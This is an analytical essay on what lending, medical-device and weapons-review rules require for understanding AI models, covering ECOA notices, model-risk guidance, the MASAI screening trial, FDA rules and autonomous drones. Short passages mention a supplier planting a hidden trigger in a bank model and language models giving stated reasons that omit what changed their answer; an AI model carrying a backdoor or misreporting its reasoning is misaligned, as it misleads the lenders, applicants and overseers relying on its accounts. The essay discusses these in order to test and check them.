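A lender can give accurate reasons for refusing a loan and still discriminate. For example, a notice may truthfully cite rental history when rental history acts as a proxy for race.

Regulation B used to include an effects test, which could make a neutral-looking practice illegal if it disproportionately affected a protected group (disparate impact). The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* describes how the CFPB removed this test in an April 2026 rule, effective 21 July. A claim under Regulation B now requires proof that the lender intentionally treated people differently. The rule prohibits neutral inputs that act as proxies only if someone designed or applied them with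 that intention. It left the section on adverse action notices unchanged.

The new rule changes which evidence matters. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of another, and finds that leaving out rent records would reduce the gap from 8 points to 3 with almost no loss of accuracy. Under the effects test, that finding could have decided a case without anyone examining the model's weights. Under the new rule, a court would want to know why the lender's staff chose rent records and whether they meant to exclude anyone. The evidence for that is in emails and meeting notes, and even a complete account of the network's computation would not provide it.

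Better Markets (2026), a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that AI models discriminate largely through neutral-looking proxies, and that disparate-impact analysis is often the only way to detect this. That seems right for a refused applicant, who can't compare her decision with thousands of others. The US Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained her rent history.

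Lenders still have reasons to measure these gaps. According to NCLC, borrowers can bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and some states allow them for other kinds of credit. The new rule also may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges it in federal court on behalf of four plaintiffs, including SolasAI, which sells software for finding less discriminatory models.

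### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors, unlike the applicant, are concerned with whether a model is sound enough for the bank to depend on. In April 2026, the three main US banking agencies replaced guidance on this subject from 2011, as the Federal Reserve announced in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides model validation into three parts. A review of conceptual soundness examines how developers designed and built the model, including their assumptions and choice of data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Suggested tests include out-of-sample testing, which uses cases that developers kept out of training, and out-of-time testing, which uses cases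 from a different period. Out-of-time testing might show a bank how a model trained on data from good years would have performed in a recession.

Conceptual soundness comes closest to requiring an understanding of the model. But the agencies accept that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be impractical, and that measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may work better. A bank could therefore train a points model on the same applications as its network and investigate the cases where the two disagree. This would be a sensible check, but it wouldn't explain the network's internals.

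Similar principles apply to models that a bank buys. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance. This is relevant to the bank whose supplier might have planted a hidden trigger, though the suggested tests are unlikely to find one.

The guidance is also not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same changes and rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

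The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions, because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. The loan network is neither generative nor agentic, so the guidance covers it. Suppose the bank has a language model read applicants' bank statements and rate the stability of their income, then feeds this rating into the network. The guidance applies to the network but not to the language model, even if a low rating was the main reason for a refusal. ECOA still applies to the refusal. Better Markets wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion, which it believes leaves banks to govern their riskiest and least-understood systems without rules. The objection is reasonable, but the guidance is voluntary, so including these systems would not have made them subject to binding rules.

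### The OCC's framework and its critics

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026). It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and covers credit decisions among other uses. The OCC uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

The OCC suggests that controls should depend more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

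Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, lists explainability and reversibility among the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI. The OCC recognises that a system's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, but holds that a bank's legal obligations stay the same. The framework creates no enforceable standards.

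Better Markets criticised the OCC's AI guidance later that month, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It complained mainly that the OCC had not addressed the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and had left banks to work out what AI means for fair lending. Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

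The law already mostly requires the first of those demands. Better Markets made this point itself in August, when it urged regulators to enforce ECOA's requirement that lenders give specific and accurate reasons. The complaint is stronger as one about enforcement. Applicants can't check whether a notice matches the model, so an examiner may be the only outsider who can, and the OCC has not told examiners that they must check.

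Better Markets also said that the OCC had neglected the responsibility of boards and senior managers, and was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The first criticism is somewhat overstated, because Morrison Foerster's summary describes a governance section under which boards may assign responsibility for AI, though "may" is weaker than the usual principle that boards are responsible. The second has some support in the text, because the OCC does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI (how much AI risk they will accept), yet lists doing so among the things a board may do.

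### Europe, Colorado and Canada

The Court of Justice of the European Union has considered whether disclosing an algorithm counts as explaining a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. EU data protection law entitles people in this position to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data.

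The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. A company might satisfy it by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

This ruling is the clearest evidence that a right to know the reasons for a decision differs from a right to know how the model works internally. Even a complete and accurate description of the scoring model's internals would fail the court's test if the customer could not understand it. The court instead suggested providing information that can be obtained by running the model again with different inputs.

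The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies to high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's wider duties for credit-scoring systems, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, until 2 December 2027.

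Colorado has shifted its AI law from preventing harm towards disclosing information. Its 2024 law would have required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, and Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that it drops both requirements. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

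Under the replacement law, a lender has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the tool's role to the consumer in plain language (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The consumer can also request the personal data the tool used, correct factual errors and ask for a meaningful human review. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes the disclosure as covering all the data AI used to deny a loan. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has since adopted detailed rules, which extend to loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can decline a human review.

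The right to correct data could help some applicants more than a better explanation would. An applicant whose file wrongly includes someone else's missed payment needs to see that record, whether the lender used a scorecard or a neural network. But a description of the tool's role is less informative than the principal reasons ECOA requires. A lender could truthfully write that an automated score was decisive without revealing what lowered it, so Colorado borrowers will still depend on the federal notice to find that out.

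Canada's rules are closer to the US guidance on model risk than to a consumer right. A guideline from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the country's financial supervisor, will apply to federally regulated banks and insurers from May 2027. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, and unlike the US guidance, the guideline doesn't exclude generative systems. Institutions must match their controls to each model's risk and consider explainability, among other things, but they don't have to produce a causal account of a network's internals.

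### How to check a reason

None of these rules requires a lender to understand its model's internal mechanisms, even if the model is a neural network. The consumer rules require accurate reasons or information that people can use, and the supervisory guidance requires evidence that the model works and that the bank knows the model's limits. But a lender can't meet the consumer rules by trusting whatever an explanation tool produces.

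The lender can test the reasons it gives by running the model again. For each applicant in a sample of those refused, it changes all the factors named in the notice to values typical of people it approves, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the notice has probably left out something important. In the earlier network example, a notice that gave only the late payment would fail, because changing that factor would raise the score only to 140. If 300 randomly chosen notices all pass, the lender can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that no more than about 1 per cent of its notices would fail.

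A lender could game this test by listing one decisive factor with three irrelevant ones, so it should also change each factor alone and see whether the score rises. This check can wrongly reject a reason when two factors duplicate each other, because the unchanged one still keeps the score down, so the lender needs to change both together. It should leave out impossible combinations, such as a new credit file with a ten-year-old account.

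These checks are stricter than Regulation B, which doesn't require a lender to show that fixing the stated problems would lead to approval. They are also easy for a lender to do, because it can run its own model as often as it likes. An applicant can't run the model, so an examiner should ask for the results.

A language model can write a fluent reason for any refusal, but that reason may not be the real one. In Anthropic's experiments, models often didn't mention the hint that had changed their answer, so a lender that copied a model's stated reason into a notice couldn't be sure it was true. To check it, the lender would have to rerun the application several times with the stated factor changed, because a language model may refuse an applicant once and approve her the next time on the same facts.

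## Why does medicine accept tools whose workings are unknown?

Medicine accepted lithium and aspirin without knowing how they worked, because experience and trials showed that they helped. Nobody is sure exactly how lithium treats bipolar disorder, and aspirin had been on sale for about 70 years before pharmacologists discovered, in the early 1970s, how it relieves pain. Some philosophers and doctors think medicine should judge AI by the same kind of evidence.

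### Results before explanations

The argument contrasts medicine with engineering. An engineer can calculate the load on every part of a bridge, so her explanation of why it will stand is good evidence that it will. Medical knowledge has much larger gaps, and convincing explanations have often been wrong. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed that women who had smaller operations lived just as long. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting more lung cancer and dying more often.

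If explanations are this unreliable, a hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate opaque one may give up a lot of accuracy for little benefit. Suppose the opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and the readable one finds 85. Among 1,000 women with cancer, the readable model would miss 50 more. On this view, regulators should treat an AI system much like a drug, approving it for specific uses after trials that compare it with existing care, and then continuing to check its results.

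This is a good argument for testing, but it assumes that models people can understand are less accurate, which, as Rudin argues, is often untrue outside images and text. The comparison with drugs is also slightly too favourable to AI, because an aspirin tablet contains the same active molecule today as it did in 1971, whereas a software company can replace its model before researchers publish a trial of it.

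### Carrying a result over to other patients

A trial measures an average effect among the people who took part. Knowing the mechanism helps doctors judge whether the result applies to anyone else. Clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, has almost no effect until enzymes in the liver convert it into its active form. About 2 per cent of white patients and about 14 per cent of Chinese patients inherit a version of one enzyme that does this poorly. A trial in Europe could therefore show a clear benefit while including very few patients for whom the drug works badly. A doctor who knows about the enzyme can order a genetic test.

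The same reasoning applies to a model. If radiologists knew that a network recognised tumours by their ragged edges, they would have some reason to expect it to work in another country, but not if it relied on a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays.

Even so, knowing the mechanism mainly helps doctors work out which patients to worry about, and they still need data on those patients to measure the problem. An account of a network's internals would also answer only part of the question, because tumours and scanners may differ between countries in ways it doesn't cover.

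Another reply is that a less accurate model might do more good if doctors understand it. An accurate prediction helps a patient only if her doctor responds to it sensibly, and doctors may ignore an opaque warning or follow it too readily. This reply is plausible for some uses, but researchers can test it by measuring how well doctors perform with each model.

### A trial with 106,000 women

Researchers ran such a test for breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial, known as MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to screening supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

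Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score as they worked and, at the end of each reading, turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. The researchers told them to recall women whose scores were above a threshold meant to pick out the riskiest 1 per cent, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women, so the trial tested the software together with radiologists who often overruled it.

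| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection rate was 29 per cent higher with AI (95 per cent confidence interval: 9 to 51 per cent), and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the increase was about 20 per cent and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become better at working with the software during the trial.

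Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some cancers would never have caused symptoms and treating them does harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if this interval ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, so AI passed narrowly. The apparent 12 per cent reduction could easily be due to chance.

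The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. From these figures one can calculate sensitivity, the share of all the known cancers that screening caught:

With AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5 per cent

Without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8 per cent

This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but detecting harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had 11 fewer. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be only about 33. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have appeared later or not at all. Reassuringly, most were small invasive cancers, and the number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to become dangerous, did not rise.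 Longer follow-up would be needed to learn whether finding the extra cancers early saves lives.

This is still an unusually strong behavioural guarantee, because the evidence comes from ordinary screening appointments, compares Transpara with existing care and includes what radiologists did with its advice. The researchers didn't need the software's code, which is a trade secret.

### Which women and which software

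The trial's evidence comes from women aged 40 to 80 at four sites in south-west Sweden, where the screening programme recalls few women by international standards. All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, though up to 35 per cent of the women eligible for screening there had an immigrant background. Some groups were too small to support any conclusion. For example, only 113 women were in the trial because of moderate hereditary risk, and screening found no cancers among them.

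Even the meaning of a score can change with the setting. The manufacturer had calibrated Transpara to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but in the Swedish trial it gave that score to 7.2 per cent. The same version gave it to 10.1 per cent of examinations in Norway, where the mammograms came from a different make of machine. A clinic that copied the trial's procedure could therefore send a different share of women to a second radiologist.

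The trial used version 1.7 of the software, and version 2.1 has been available to clinics since December 2024. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. Of 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 642 received a score of 10 from the old version and 689 from the new one. Of 200 interval cancers, 90 received a 10 from the old version and 89 from the new one, but 24 had lost that score and 23 others had gained it. Under the Swedish procedure, the update would have changed which of these women had a second radiologist look at their mammograms, but barely changed how many.

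The new version probably works at least as well as the old one. The evidence is Larsen and colleagues' comparison of scores on old images, which doesn't show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores.

### Good scores that concealed faults

Hospitals often adopt models with much less evidence than this, sometimes only a good score on past records. A model can score well and still have a serious fault, and researchers have found such faults in different ways.

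In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. But another system, which produced readable rules, had learned from the same data that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The researchers decided the network was too risky to use, since it had probably learned the same pattern and might have led hospitals to send these patients home.

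Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) retold this story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and built a readable model that predicted about as well as the best opaque models they tried. The readable model also treated asthma as protective, but doctors could see this and remove it.

Testing the network on more hospitals would probably not have exposed the fault, because other hospitals also give asthma patients extra care. The network accurately predicted outcomes for patients who received the usual treatment, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know who would be safe without that treatment. A trial that followed the network's advice might have revealed the problem, but only through patients' deaths. Inspection worked much better here, though the researchers inspected a readable model rather than the network's internals. They could also have run the network on the same patient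 with and without asthma, if anyone had thought of asthma beforehand.

A wider test exposed a weakness in a model that reads chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images from two institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the images from one and about 1 per cent of those from the other. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.815 on images from a third.

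The researchers also found that a network could identify which institution an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined images. Heat maps suggested that the network got some of this information from the metal markers that staff place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right.

Models for detecting COVID-19 had a similar problem, because developers often took images of infected and uninfected patients from different collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that the AUROC fell from about 0.99 on images from familiar sources to below 0.8 on images from new ones. They used heat maps and artificially altered images to find out why, and identified printed text and the position of patients' shoulders among the likely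 shortcuts. A hospital could have rejected these models from the test on new sources alone. The inspection was more useful to developers, who needed to know what to fix. Inspection would also matter if a new hospital's images contained the same shortcut, because the model would then pass the test there too.

Testing on patient records exposed the weakness of a widely used sepsis alarm, without any inspection of its internals. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it in 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues) reported an AUROC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

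At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alarm in 6,971 of these stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 843 of the alarms, about one in eight, were correct. The model was proprietary, but the researchers needed only its predictions and the patients' records. Any hospital with the model could have run this check before switching on the alarm.

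### Explanations shown to clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether doctors notice such faults themselves when the software shows its reasons. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model strongly favoured pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had supposedly influenced the prediction.

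| Help given | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. That should have warned the clinicians, but the heat maps didn't significantly reduce the harm. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be biased in this way, so training might help. Doctors may also be more careful with real patients than in the study's online survey. Still, these results give little reason to think that a heat map makes a poor model safe to use.

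Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had predicted this kind of problem in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). If a heat map highlights part of a lung where the model has detected pneumonia, the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to fluid in the lung, the outline of the heart or some quirk of the image that no radiologist would use. Because the location looks sensible, she may assume the reason is too. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough testing on varied patients as the better safeguard. They think explanations are more useful to developers looking for faults than to doctors deciding about one patient. The experiments with randomised networks described earlier, in which some heat maps barely changed, support their caution.

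*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, replies that even an approximate explanation can improve doctors' working understanding of a model, make them more accurate when they use it and help them justify their decisions. Jabbour and colleagues' results are compatible with a small gain of this kind when the model is good. But hospitals usually want explanations to protect against bad models, and the evidence that explanations do this is much weaker.

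### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. The evidence it requires depends on the risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. Most makers of AI devices only have to show that theirs is substantially equivalent to an existing one, often by testing it on stored images with known diagnoses. New kinds of device face closer scrutiny, but neither route requires makers to explain how the model works internally. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images, after a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The system detected about 87 per cent of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others.

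A significant change to a device normally needs a new review. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer describes what it intends to change, how it will test each new version, what results the version must achieve and what risks the changes bring. Once the plan is approved, it can release updates that stay within it. The two versions of Transpara show why the choice of test matters. If a plan had required only a count of the interval cancers given a score of 10, the totals would have been 90 and 89, and the count would not have shown that 47 cancers had moved into or out of that group.

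Some software escapes device regulation altogether. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains the four conditions that the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns, such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
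4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition comes closest to requiring an explanation, but it doesn't require an account of the model's internals. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, the patients covered and the inputs required, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. With this information, a doctor can check a recommendation against the patient's record and her own knowledge, even if she can't follow the calculation. The FDA's guidance does not address tools that rely on proprietary algorithms or new kinds of data, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

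The 2026 guidance is looser than its predecessor in one respect. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of options, but the FDA will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Covington reports that the FDA still thinks software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth condition, because a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for the software's advice. That concern is reasonable for a sepsis alarm, even a well-documented one.

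Opaque software can therefore reach patients, but its maker has to give the FDA evidence that it works. Software that doctors can check is exempt from this requirement, on the assumption that they will check it. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is a reason to doubt that assumption, although it used software that reads X-rays, which could never qualify for the exemption.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

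Utah is testing a different approach, in which doctors check every decision at first and fewer as evidence builds up. In October 2026 an AI system from the company Nolla Health began issuing initial prescriptions for acne there. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the three stages of review:

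| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | The rest of the one-year pilot | Reviews a sample each week |

The system is for adults and cannot prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. It uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to choose from treatments that people have approved in advance. These limits probably do more for safety than any explanation would, because even a badly wrong choice will usually be a cream the patient can stop using. The more serious danger is that the patient's spots are not acne.

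Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. This is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial's, because agreement doesn't show whether patients' skin improved or how they would have fared with an ordinary appointment. Clinicians who see the system's recommendation before forming their own view may also be inclined to accept it.

The stages are too small to rule out uncommon errors. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per cent on the rate of serious errors. If the next 500 also have none, the bound falls to 0.5 per cent, provided that the system hasn't changed and the reviewers would have noticed any error. The weekly samples could take a long time to improve on this. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a week, physicians review 20 of them and one prescription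 in 1,000 contains a serious error. The system would make a serious error about once every five weeks, but reviewers would see one only about once a year, the length of the pilot.

Patients have some legal protection. Nolla's agreement with the state (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. The agreement relaxes only state rules, so Nolla is still responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. The exemption for decision support seems unlikely to apply, because the FDA counts any photograph that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical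 image.

Utah is already considering permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law, published in November, that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Only the first stage of Nolla's pilot would meet that definition.

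## What must a legal review of an autonomous weapon be able to predict?

Utah could let an AI system start prescribing because doctors checked its first decisions and a poor choice of acne cream does little harm. Armed forces can't introduce a weapon that way, so the law requires most states to review a new weapon before they use it. The review is harder for an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it, because the reviewers have to predict choices that a soldier would otherwise make.

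### Article 36

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties, including Russia, China, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel and India are not, but the United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks every state must carry out reviews, because a state can't obey the laws of war without knowing whether its weapons comply. Article 36 doesn't set a procedure or require states to publish their findings, so outsiders rarely see a review.

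Reviewers don't have to foresee every misuse. They consider a weapon's normal or expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it. They mainly ask whether the weapon belongs to a banned class, causes needless suffering or can't be aimed at a military target. Soldiers and commanders then apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to each attack. When software chooses the targets, some of that work moves into the review:

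| Rule | What a person normally judges | What reviewers have to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is this a military target? | How often the system will mistake a civilian vehicle, or a soldier who is surrendering, for a target |
| Proportionality | Would the expected civilian harm be excessive compared with the military advantage? | How many strikes will go wrong, and how much damage each will do |
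| Precautions | Has everything feasible been done to verify the target, and should the attack stop? | Whether the system will notice a change and stop, and what it will do if it loses contact |

The commander still has to judge proportionality, because the value of destroying a particular tank depends on her plans. But she can't weigh the expected harm against that value unless someone has given her a reasonable estimate of the harm.

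### Reviewing a drone that hunts tanks

Suppose an army wants a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds. The reviewers start with the intended use. The drone's neural network learns what a tank looks like from images, so the reviewers have to define the use by the conditions those images represent, such as open country in summer.

Next they examine the test evidence. If the network makes no mistakes on 3,000 images of civilian vehicles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its error rate. But performance may depend on the setting. If the images are divided equally among the eight combinations of day or night, summer or winter, and town or country, each combination has only 375 images, and the bound for each is 0.8 per cent. Some failures appear only in flight, and an army might manage 50 realistic flights. If there are no failures in those flights,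 the bound is 6 per cent.

An enemy will also try to change what the drone sees. Camouflage and decoys can make it miss tanks or waste ammunition, but an enemy might also want it to kill the wrong people. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that adversaries would manipulate such weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also asked whether it had assessed the risk of adversaries using such incidents to turn allies against hosting American forces. A reviewer can learn little about this danger from an error rate measured on ordinary images, because an enemy who finds one image that fools the network can use it repeatedly.

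The reviewers then set limits on use. Suppose the network recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks, and the army sends enough drones to attack every vehicle it identifies as a tank. In an area with 10 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, the drones would hit 9.5 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles on average. In a city with one tank and 10,000 civilian vehicles, they would hit about one tank and 10 civilian vehicles. The network is equally accurate in both places, but the second attack would be very hard to justify. An approval therefore has to restrict where the army can use the drone, how long it can search and how many civilian vehicles it is likely to meet.

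The reviewers can now approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions. Soldiers must be able to follow those conditions, so an order can say "do not use in snow" but not "do not use on inputs unlike the training data".

The army has to review the drone again when its software changes, because a retrained network with the same test score can behave differently in conditions the test didn't cover. The reviewers can easily run the new version on the stored images, but they can't easily repeat 50 flights every month. They could approve a programme of updates in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, if they set tests that each version must pass. If the drone kept learning during a war, they would have no fixed version to review.

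### What the Pentagon requires

American policy is much more detailed than Article 36. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean a person must approve each strike.

Under the directive, tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for instructions. After any later change, testers must check that safety features still work. If machine learning changes how the system operates, the system must go through testing again.

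Trained operators need controls they can readily understand, information about the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require that relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation be transparent and auditable.

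The demand for auditable methods concerns how developers built the system, so a developer could meet it with good records of data and design even if nobody could explain how the weights recognise a tank. Aviation regulators have proposed using similar evidence in place of tracing each line of code.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with a legal review each time. Some weapons are exempt, including certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the Pentagon can waive the senior review when a military need is urgent.

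The directive dates from 2012. The 2023 rewrite expanded it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the rewrite an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has also said little about how it applies the review process to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much testing the Pentagon treats as sufficient.

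On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to use it to tighten the definitions. The requirements described above come from the 2023 text. Annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but a newer text will not necessarily be stricter, because the same order directs the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reverses several earlier oversight requirements.

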